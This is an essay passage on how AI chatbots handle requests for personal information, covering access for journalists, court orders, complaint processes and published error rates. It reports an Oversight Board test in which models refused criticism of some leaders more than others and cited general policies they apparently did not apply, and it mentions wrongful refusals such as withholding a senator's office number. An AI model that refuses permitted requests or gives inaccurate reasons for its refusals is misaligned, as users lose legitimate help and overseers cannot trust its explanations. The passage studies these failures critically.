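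Deciding who qualifies is difficult. The Oversight Board approved of Meta judging newsworthiness by a post's content rather than by whether its author is a journalist. A service that accepted only press cards would exclude a bystander who had filmed police violence, and a stalker might buy or steal a reporter's login. Access should therefore be limited to particular records for a particular investigation, and someone should check how people use it.

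A judge can already order someone to reveal an address, or let a claimant serve papers another way, after considering whether the person is hiding from the claimant. A chatbot can't hold a hearing to find this out, but it can help the tenant draft the application. Going to court takes time, though, and a tenant who is owed a small deposit may give up.

Targets need a way to object, though most will never learn that anyone asked about them. Developers could let people find out what a model reveals about them and ask for corrections, whether or not they use the product. People shouldn't have to prove their identity with information more sensitive than what they want removed. The process should be easy to find. In 2022, according to Meta, users reporting a privacy violation had to click through two menus and search for the term. Meta has since made changes and lists the Oversight Board's request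 for a quick way to remove private information as complete.

Even a good complaints system favours people with time, confidence or staff. In June 2026, the board raised a similar problem with sexualised deepfakes, which victims who aren't public figures often have to report themselves, according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026). The woman in the viral video may not know where to complain, so the default has to protect her before she complains.

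Finally, developers could publish how often their models refuse requests for each type of information, separately for office-holders and private people. The figures should cover wrongful refusals, such as withholding the senator's office number, and wrongful disclosures, such as giving out an address that should have been withheld. Meta told the Oversight Board that its error rates on privacy were similar to those in other areas, but it gave no figures. Refusal rates alone wouldn't prove bias, because people ask different questions about senators and neighbours. Results from paired-target tests would make the rates easier to interpret.

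A model's explanation for a refusal isn't reliable evidence of the rule it follows. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, they refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked about Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, but wrote the flyer for Donald Trump or King Charles. The test used only a few prompts and didn't cover privacy. Still, a model that cites a "policy on private individuals" when refusing to give out an address may have no such policy, and only comparing its responses to requests about many people would show this.

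Developers also need to be careful about the figures they publish. If a developer reported refusals for each named person, anyone could see how many people were trying to find that person.
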